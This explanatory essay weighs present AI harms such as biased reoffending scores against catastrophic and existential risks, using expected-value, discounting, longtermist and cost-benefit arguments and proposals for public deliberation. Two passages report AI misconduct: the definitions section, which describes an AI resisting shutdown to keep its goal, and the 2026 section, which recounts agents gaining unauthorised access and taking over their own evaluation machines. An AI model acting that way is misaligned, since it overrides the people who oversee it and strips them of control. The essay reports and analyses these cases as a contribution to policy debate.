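# Public Deliberation and the Ranking of Present and Long-Term AI Risks

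## The two kinds of AI risk and the dispute over which comes first

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause harm, and many of the scientists who build them think later systems could cause much more. Software that guides courts, lenders and hospitals has in some cases treated disadvantaged groups worse than others. By some accounts, future systems could kill very large numbers of people or even cause human extinction. Money, staff and political attention for addressing these dangers are limited, and for a decade researchers, companies and governments have disagreed about how to divide them between what are usually called "short-term" and "long-term" risks.

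Suppose a government has a fixed budget of $100 million a year for AI safety. One ministry wants to hire auditors to check the programs that score loan applicants, benefit claimants and defendants, as well as lawyers to help people those programs have wronged. Another wants to hire engineers to test the most capable models before release, to see whether they would help somebody build a biological weapon or escape their operators' control. A few purchases, such as a public register of AI incidents, would serve both ministries. Most would not, since testing an advanced model for weapons knowledge doesn't help a claimant whose benefits have stopped. Should ministers, experts, the companies themselves, or a group of ordinary citizens who have studied the matter decide how to split the money?

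### Terms

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, in some cases at growing scale, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation and job loss. For example, a lender's program might turn down sound applicants from one neighbourhood. Catastrophic risks are AI outcomes that could kill or ruin very large numbers of people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes to such outcomes. The first is accident and misuse. Researchers have shown that a system built to design medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, and similar methods might yield new pathogens. The second is AI systems that pursue goals of their own. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, and a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not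 then reach that goal. If it were also far more intelligent than its operators, they might be unable to correct it.

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An engineered pathogen would count only if nobody survived it, or if the survivors could never rebuild. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and proponents both use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They prefer to reserve "existential" for extinction, the outcome that dominates discussion of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's wider sense also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The wider sense seems better for setting budgets, since a government would presumably pay to prevent an endless worldwide tyranny even though people would live through it.

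Priority setting means deciding how to divide money, staff, legal effort and political attention among risks. This is different from saying which risks worry people most. A voter may fear online fraud more than a pandemic but still want additional funding to go to vaccines, because the police already have a fraud squad.

In public deliberation, ordinary people receive information, hear opposing views and discuss them before giving a judgement. For example, a town might invite residents to question engineers and civil-liberties groups over three evenings before the council buys a face-recognition system. A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that deliberates on everyone's behalf. One might consist of sixty residents, balanced by age, sex, income and region, who spend several weekends discussing the 100 million dollars and then report to parliament.

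### The dispute since 2016

Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early and influential complaint in *Nature* that talk of future AI crowds out the harms of existing AI. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and came away convinced that the field had no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of autonomous systems on the people involved, even though hospitals and courtrooms were already using them. Meanwhile, hypothetical cases dominated public debate, above all that of a machine that comes to rule or destroy humanity.

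They gave three examples of what the debate was missing. Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding names to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software used to estimate the risk of reoffending mistakenly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. In a hospital study, a program for predicting complications of pneumonia instructed doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records the program used to learn who needed further care.

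Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying such effects, so they were already making a claim about priorities. They did not measure how much attention the hypothetical cases took from the real ones. The distraction hypothesis, which holds that hypothetical risks draw attention away from present ones, went largely untested until Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments on it and did not find the effect, as they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

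The argument became public in 2023. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. No leader of Meta signed. The organisers hoped to open up discussion because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to a short preamble that DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part.

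The sentence compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and leaves open how extinction ranks against other AI problems such as biased software or fraud. Opponents still often took it as a demand to put extinction first among AI problems. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, spoke of grappling with misuse and misinformation while "also" confronting the threat to human existence. Neither the sentence nor the release gave a figure for how a government should divide its money between these risks.

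The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argues that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI is hurting now. It includes environmental damage among the present harms. By one estimate, a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues identify two objections in the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shut other people out.

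Other writers refused to choose between present and long-term risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. The philosopher Huw Price criticized *Nature*'s editorial directly. His *Big bang, low bar* (2024) starts from the safety-engineering rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the species. He argued that wrongly dismissing such a threat would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to set it aside. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise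 to meet that burden.

Price's rule is a sound reason to put catastrophic risks on the list, but it does not determine how much to spend on them. Price accepted that time and money are finite and recommended a joined-up approach to both kinds of risk, arguing that this would reduce inefficient specialisation. That would save a little money, but the two ministries would still compete for the rest.

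### Why the labels mislead

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) reviews how researchers have used terms such as "short-term" and "long-term" and finds that they combine four separate dimensions. Capabilities concern whether the harm comes from today's systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts concern whether the effects on society fall now or far in the future. Certainty is how well anyone understands the problem, and extremity is its scale. Each dimension is a spectrum, and a risk can be at the near end of one and the far end of another.

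Three risks show the difficulty. The placements below are rough, and some would move with a person's beliefs about AI progress.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racially skewed reoffending scores | Current systems | Immediate, with effects that may last for decades | High, since investigators have measured the errors | Grave for the defendants, far short of a catastrophe |
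| AI help with a biological weapon | Current or somewhat more advanced systems | Possibly within a few years | Moderate and disputed | Up to millions of deaths or more |
| Loss of control over a superhuman system | Far more advanced systems | Date disputed, effects possibly permanent | Low | Up to extinction |

Only the reoffending scores fit their usual label of "present" risk at all well, and even their effects may outlast the software. People usually call the biological weapon a "long-term" risk because of its scale, although it might be possible soon and without superhuman AI.

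The labels also hide whole areas of work. Prunkl and Whittlestone were most interested in the lasting effects of existing systems, such as whether today's algorithms could make inequalities irreversible, or whether products that collect a lot of data are slowly changing what people expect of privacy. Researchers in "short-term" programmes tend to overlook such questions because the effects are slow, and researchers in "long-term" programmes tend to overlook them because the technology is ordinary.

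Prunkl and Whittlestone traced at least one well-known quarrel to the same confusion. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and could achieve anything.

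### How 2026 blurred the line

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long series of actions by themselves) gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing by OpenAI. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose systems the agents attacked. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the agents, which ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation, followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

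The break-in was a present harm, since it involved existing systems and the damage fell far short of catastrophe. But the agents acted beyond what anyone had permitted, as people who fear loss of control had described in advance. Christiano himself noted that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences from the feared scenario, and a single incident cannot show that more capable agents would behave differently. It does show that money spent on containing agents can protect against both kinds of risk.

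Official bodies have begun to list the two kinds of risk together. A law firm's summary on Mondaq of a 2026 report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights includes discrimination, privacy violations and the spread of risks "beyond human control", and cites the OpenAI incident as evidence of the last.

The timing of long-term AI risks is now in dispute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By August the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in its scenario,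 and calculated that a steady 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), by November Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning that AI systems would speed up the research that improves them.

A much larger panel gave very different forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) answered questions in April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80%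 chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts were very uncertain about the year, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These forecasts predict different things. Replacing programmers is easier than surpassing professionals in every office job, and the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The panel also answered before the July incident. Still, different definitions cannot fully explain a gap of two decades, and the newest evidence is mixed. On November 5 METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years,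 mostly with the help of AI. As Mother Jones notes, Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

One of the panel's forecasts already looks too cautious. Its groups gave medians of between three and four hours for the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey had closed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites evidence of slower progress. In OpenAI's records of its own research work, the length of task that AI could manage grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts imply. Even people who are alarmed about AI do not agree on what will happen in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%.

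The difference affects what the government with the fixed budget should fund, because research that takes ten years to produce results is worthwhile if the panel is right but nearly worthless if Kokotajlo is.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument since 2016 has run together questions that need different kinds of answer.

How likely each harm is, and whether money can make it less likely, are empirical questions, even where the evidence is thin. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Such an event would be a disaster but could fall well short of a catastrophe, so two people could accept both figures and still disagree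 entirely about extinction. They could also agree on the danger but disagree about whether money can reduce it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which Prunkl and Whittlestone take to mean that nobody could yet do productive work on the problem.

People can agree on how likely a harm is and still disagree about how much it matters. Two officials might both put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 1%. One gives great weight to the generations who would never be born, as longtermists do. The other believes that a government owes most to people alive today, or to the worst off among them. They would divide the 100 million dollars differently, and better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

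On the question of who may decide, the *Nature* editors' objection to a debate run by technology executives has force whatever the probability of extinction. Crawford and Calo had made a related, narrower point when they suggested that analysts of police software consult the communities the police were watching. Price wanted decision-makers to listen to the experts who raise the alarm, and observed that the institutions that ought to weigh their warnings did not yet exist. These positions can be reconciled. An engineer who knows how a model behaves can speak with authority about what it might do, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much a living claimant's loss should count against the lives of people in 2100, and a vote of citizens cannot change the odds of a catastrophe.

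Public deliberation is one proposal for joining the two, in which experts supply the evidence and citizens judge what matters most. The sixty residents with their 100 million dollars would then depend on forecasters whose estimates differ by more than twenty years, and somebody would have to choose which forecasters to invite.

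## Moral and economic arguments for weighing the two

Economists usually compare a sure benefit with an uncertain one by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. A vaccine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90% chance of doing nothing saves 100 people in expected value. The method requires a number for the size and probability of every outcome. People who argue over present harms and catastrophic risks mostly disagree about which numbers to use, or about whether to settle the question with numbers at all.

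### One billion dollars, two uses

Suppose a government can spend one billion dollars on one of two programmes. The first is certain to prevent 200 deaths, for example by correcting faulty software that hospitals use to decide which patients need urgent care. The second slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. Call that reduction Δp. If the money cuts the chance from 2% to 1.9%, Δp is 1 in 1,000.

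The second programme prevents an expected 330 million × Δp deaths, which equals the first programme's 200 when Δp is about 6 in 10 million. If Δp is 1 in 100,000, the second programme prevents 3,300 expected deaths and is far better on this measure, but if Δp is 1 in 100 million, it prevents 3.3 and is far worse.

A catastrophe might also prevent later generations from being born. Suppose officials count those people too, and that this multiplies the lives at stake by a hundred, to 33 billion.

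| Δp | Expected lives saved, counting 330 million | Expected lives saved, counting 33 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,300 | 330,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.3 | 330 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.033 | 3.3 |

The larger count changes the decision only in the middle row, where it raises the expected number of lives saved from 3.3 to 330, which is more than 200. Whatever they think about future generations, two officials should choose the catastrophe programme if they both accept a Δp of 1 in 100,000, and save the 200 if they both accept 1 in 10 billion. Their values matter only when Δp lies between about 6 in a billion and 6 in 10 million. Outside that band, any disagreement about which programme has the higher expected value must come from a disagreement about the probabilities. The band gets wider as one official counts more future people, so it is wider when that official is a longtermist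 who counts a great many.

Δp is not the chance of the catastrophe itself, which could be 10% even if the programme did nothing to lower it.

### Discounting

Governments usually count a benefit for less the later it arrives. Economists often set the yearly discount rate, r, with a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, or how much less people value a benefit simply because it comes later. In the second term, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With δ at 1%, g at 2% and η at 1, the discount rate is 3%.

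At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved 100 years from now counts for 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05 of a life saved today. If the catastrophe in the example would come in a century, the 3,300 expected lives shrink to about 170, and the government should save the 200 people. At 2% they shrink only to about 455, and the government should fund the catastrophe programme. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies use rates of 2%, 3% and 7%, so an official's choice of rate can decide which programme is chosen.

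Part of the formula makes sense for money but not for lives. If people in 2126 are richer than people today, an extra dollar will do less for them, and it may be fair to let them pay for their own comforts, but that doesn't mean their deaths will matter less. Most moral philosophers think the remaining term, δ, should be zero, since a person's date of birth seems no better a reason for neglecting her than her place of birth. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today outweighs more than two million deaths 500 years from now.

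Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, say that moral philosophers almost universally agree on a zero rate, but they cite a survey in which only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting agreed. A few philosophers defend some partiality towards one's own contemporaries, much as parents may favour their own children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that such partiality would justify enough discounting to matter.

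The discount rate makes little difference to much of the AI dispute. If the danger is ten years away, as some forecasters believe, a 3% annual rate still values each life lost then at 74% of a life lost today. Discounting becomes decisive only when the argument depends on people who will live centuries from now.

### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend this view for the most important decisions, such as how a society should spend its money. They count the far future as starting about a century from now.

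"The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts with the number of people who could exist. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, there are 100 trillion lives to come. Settling the solar system or creating conscious digital minds could make the number vastly larger. The paper uses three estimates of future lives, labelled restricted (10¹⁴), low (10¹⁸) and main (10²⁴), and readers are invited to substitute their own.

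Most actions have no predictable effect on such a distant future, but some could determine which of several lasting conditions the world settles into. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill compare the benefits of preventing such outcomes with those of insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent a death from malaria for about $4,000, or save 0.025 lives per $100.

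| Use of $100 | Lives saved, restricted estimate | Low estimate | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, and its figure has the weakest support of the four. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a Δp of 1 in 100,000, as in the top row of the budget example. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their estimate would have to be 4,000 times too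 high for bednets to be the better choice, but that margin is less reassuring than it would be for a measured quantity, because the estimate is the product of two guesses.

Greaves and MacAskill also use the AI example to answer an ethical objection. Many people think it is good to make people happy but no loss if happy people never come to exist. On that view, the only loss from extinction is the lives it cuts short. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could ruin the future without causing extinction. A dictator might use advanced AI to crush every rebellion and then hand power to a system built to keep his ideology in place forever. Preventing that would help people who will exist either way.

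They also argue that people ought to act on these sums. They say one should choose an option close to the best available when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and the action violates no serious constraint. In their view, rich societies today sacrifice far less than the most they could be morally required to.

### Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic

Many critics reject longtermist ethics. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) instead grants that more happy lives make the world better, but argues that longtermists' calculations are wrong.

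Humanity could avoid extinction this century and still go extinct in a later one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming humanity could last another billion years. Thorstad points out that this figure holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. The risk in each century must be no more than one or two in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. People alive today cannot make the next ten million centuries safe, and many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%.

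Thorstad's second correction concerns the other dangers that remain after a government has dealt with one. If humanity runs a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect only about four more centuries, which means 40 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion. Thorstad reworked a well-known estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In one version of the original estimate, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20% background risk, and with the programme's effect confined to this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Many governments would still pay that for a year of life, but the best global health charities save one for about $100.

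The third correction is to the assumption that future populations will be as large as planets can support. Birth rates have been below replacement in most rich countries for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are born after today. He acknowledges that the projection may be wrong, and a forecast of family size over several centuries is hardly more reliable than a guess about settling space.

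With a 20% risk in every later century, the estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example falls from 100 lives per $100 to about 0.04. This is still slightly above the figure for bednets, but the gap is far too small to trust. With a 1% risk, the estimate would be about one life per $100, forty times the figure for bednets.

Longtermists can answer that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, in which case surviving the present danger would protect an enormous future. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis. The longtermist argument therefore depends heavily on optimism about later centuries, because surviving this century gains relatively little if every later one is just as dangerous.

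Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that effects on the far future determine the best choice in fewer cases than longtermists suppose. Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, lists three reasons: the effects of an action may fade, people may be unable to predict the effects that last, and they may struggle to recognise the options that would matter most.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

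Even when calculated correctly, expected value can favour choices that most people would find reckless. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the thousand die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory that requires such gambles "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

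They offer two replies. The first draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. A person who is certain to receive a benefit is offered a much larger prize in exchange for a tiny drop in probability. That seems a good trade, but after enough such trades the person is left with a minute chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who objects to the final gamble must reject at least one of the trades, which means turning down a prize, however large, to avoid a trivial loss of probability.

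The second reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars is supposed to change the odds by ten times as much. They admit that the reply is weaker for an individual donor, since giving $10,000 changes the odds by only about one in ten billion.

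The helmet comparison is imperfect because when millions of cyclists wear helmets, some certainly survive crashes that would otherwise have killed them, and researchers can count the survivors. A government that pays for a Δp of 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly never see an effect or learn whether its estimate was right. Still, governments often prepare for rare disasters, and a reduction of that size in a danger to the whole country doesn't seem absurdly small. The objection is much stronger at 1 in 100 million, where the catastrophe programme is the better choice only if officials count people not yet born.

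### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments can avoid many of these difficulties by leaving the distant future out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley argue that strong longtermism would in principle justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and that no democracy could sustain such a policy. They instead apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

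The method begins with what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, which economists estimate partly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this figure as its "value of a statistical life" for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

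Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. This gives an American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

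They then propose a package of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety work. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. Five billion deaths in a world of fewer than nine billion people means that at least five in nine die. Among 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 expected lives.
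2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even with the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate. In that case, about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider other assumptions more reasonable: a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. With these, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

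The argument depends almost entirely on the cut of 0.1 percentage points in risk, which they support with a thought experiment instead of a derivation. They consider every version of the world that fits the present evidence, weighted by its likelihood, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand, which they call a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. If the true risk is only a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove a third of the total risk to break even.

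The calculation is also much stronger for pandemics than for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI. The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on speculation about extinction. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. There has been no comparable AI disaster on which to base the same calculation. But the AI measures cost so little that they would pay for themselves if they lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

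A programme that passes the test is worth its cost, but it isn't necessarily the top priority. The hospital software in the budget example costs $5 million per life saved and would also pass. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per expected life saved, or $4.3 million after discounting at 7%, so on their cautious assumptions it would rank only slightly ahead of the software. Their scheme counts future generations only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

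### The case for present harms

These sums count deaths, but most present harms from AI are of other kinds, such as a refused loan or a defendant wrongly flagged as high-risk. Analysts could try to put a price on those too. But the strongest arguments for giving priority to present harms rest on the premise that officials should not decide by adding everything up and comparing totals.

Some of the victims are known, such as a claimant whose benefits a faulty program has stopped. Philosophers who hold non-aggregative views compare people's claims one at a time. In the budget example with a Δp of 1 in 100,000, the chance of survival would rise by that amount for each of 330 million people, while each of the 200 would be saved from death. None of the 330 million has a claim nearly as strong, so on this view the government should save the 200, even though it gives up 3,300 expected lives.

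Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would imply that a Briton had no duty to fight in the Second World War, because one soldier makes only a tiny difference to any other person. But they concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen argues that they have not shown non-aggregative views to be mistaken, and that longtermists would do better to argue against such views than to try to accommodate them.

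The argument depends on knowing who the victims are. Suppose the 200 could be patients at any hospital in the country next year. The software programme then lowers everyone's risk by about 6 in 10 million, and the catastrophe programme lowers it by 1 in 100,000, more than sixteen times as much. Comparing claims one at a time now favours the catastrophe programme. The argument therefore supports lawyers and compensation for people whom software has already wronged much more strongly than it supports audits to protect future applicants.

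Present harms also fall unequally. An engineered pandemic would threaten nearly everyone, whereas the errors in the reoffending scores fell most heavily on black defendants. Adding up harms misses this difference, because the total is the same whether a burden is spread across the population or concentrated on people who were already badly off. When the software belongs to the state, the state itself commits the wrong. Many people believe that a duty to stop wronging someone, and to make amends, comes before a general duty to do good, and Thorstad mentions such reparative duties among the possible grounds for resisting longtermism.

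An appeal to rights goes further. If a claimant has a right to a fair hearing, a minister may not cancel it to spend the money where it would do more expected good. Greaves and MacAskill accept constraints of this kind and don't think long-term benefits would justify atrocities. In their view, spending decisions rarely break such constraints. A critic could answer that a government breaks one if it leaves a program it knows to be discriminatory in place so that it can spend the money on research on future models.

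Cost-benefit analysts have tried to account for justice by asking what people would pay for it. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Justice once considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. But this method makes access depend on other people's generosity, and anyone who believes access is a right thinks the state owes it even if those people would pay nothing. Rights alone do not determine a budget, however, because every state limits what it spends on its courts, and the people whom a reckless company might kill in a catastrophe also have rights.

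Another argument for prioritising present harms is that efforts to reduce them can be tested. Investigators can measure a program's errors, order a correction and measure again, whereas nobody can run a trial on extinction. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, wants to concentrate on known problems such as biased outputs and the loss of privacy instead of speculative ones. Being able to test results is a real advantage, but supporters of work on present harms shouldn't treat good evidence for bednets against malaria as evidence that audits of benefits software work. An auditing programme would need its own trials.

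The probabilities of catastrophe may be too unreliable to use. Shulman and Thornley admit that machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in one survey when the questions changed slightly. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to secure the future by spreading Christianity by force and would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They think their argument survives such ignorance, but consider this one of the weakest points in their case. If nobody can tell whether Δp is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million, a government might reasonably choose the 200 people it knows it can save.

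### The precautionary reply

Price draws the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. Emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Rough probabilities are unavoidable in any case. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later questioned put it at about 1 in 100. The managers could not avoid judging the risk by calling the estimates unreliable, because launching also relied on an assumption about how likely a disaster was.

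An expected-value calculation makes this reply more precise. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that Δp is 1 in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 100 million. The catastrophe programme then saves 333 expected lives, more than the 200 saved by the certain option, even though the official believes the programme is probably close to useless. Doubt about the estimate is therefore not enough to make the certain option better.

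But the same arithmetic would favour any programme whose supporters made a large enough claim for it. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right about the chance of disaster, but the official still needs to know whether the money would reduce that chance.

Precaution can also do harm. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation might deprive people of new medicines. The principle applies to existing systems as well as future ones. The philosopher Heather Douglas, on whom Price relies, observes that criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. A court that applied the same caution to software would require proof that a score predicting whether a defendant will reoffend was accurate before a judge saw it.

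The official would do better to find out more before spending the billion. If research could reveal which Δp was correct, the government would fund the catastrophe programme in the one case in ten where it works and save the 200 people in the other nine. That would raise the expected number of lives saved from 333 to 510. Greaves and MacAskill also recommend funding research into which efforts to improve the future are effective. But such research takes time, and if the shortest forecasts are right, the government may have to choose before the results arrive.

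## Arguments for and against letting the public decide

If a government has to choose before better research arrives, a minister who answers to an elected parliament normally makes the decision in a democracy, using poor evidence. Supporters of public deliberation want ordinary people to take a more direct part. Much of the argument over their proposal concerns democratic legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind even people who disagree with them.

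### Consent to a shared risk

When a surgeon proposes an operation, the patient decides whether to have it, even though the surgeon knows far more about the odds. The patient will live with the result, and only she can say how much pain an extra year of life is worth. Individuals can't refuse a catastrophic risk from AI in this way. If a company loses control of a powerful system, people who never used it may die, so the nearest thing to the patient's consent is a collective decision. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) want proposals for reducing catastrophic risk to go through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider group of citizens, because those citizens will bear the risk.

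Scientists can estimate a risk, but their estimates don't determine how low it must be to be acceptable. Around 2000, physicists examined whether a new American particle collider might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a risk as high as one published upper bound would have been unacceptable, even given the experiments' benefits.

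The same is true of measures against catastrophe. Nick Bostrom has considered a world in which some new technology would destroy civilisation by default, and suggested that preventing this might require constant surveillance, perhaps with cameras and microphones that everyone had to wear. Cremer and Kemp observe that some people would welcome this and others would be appalled. Expertise in weapons or software gives nobody special authority to decide between those views.

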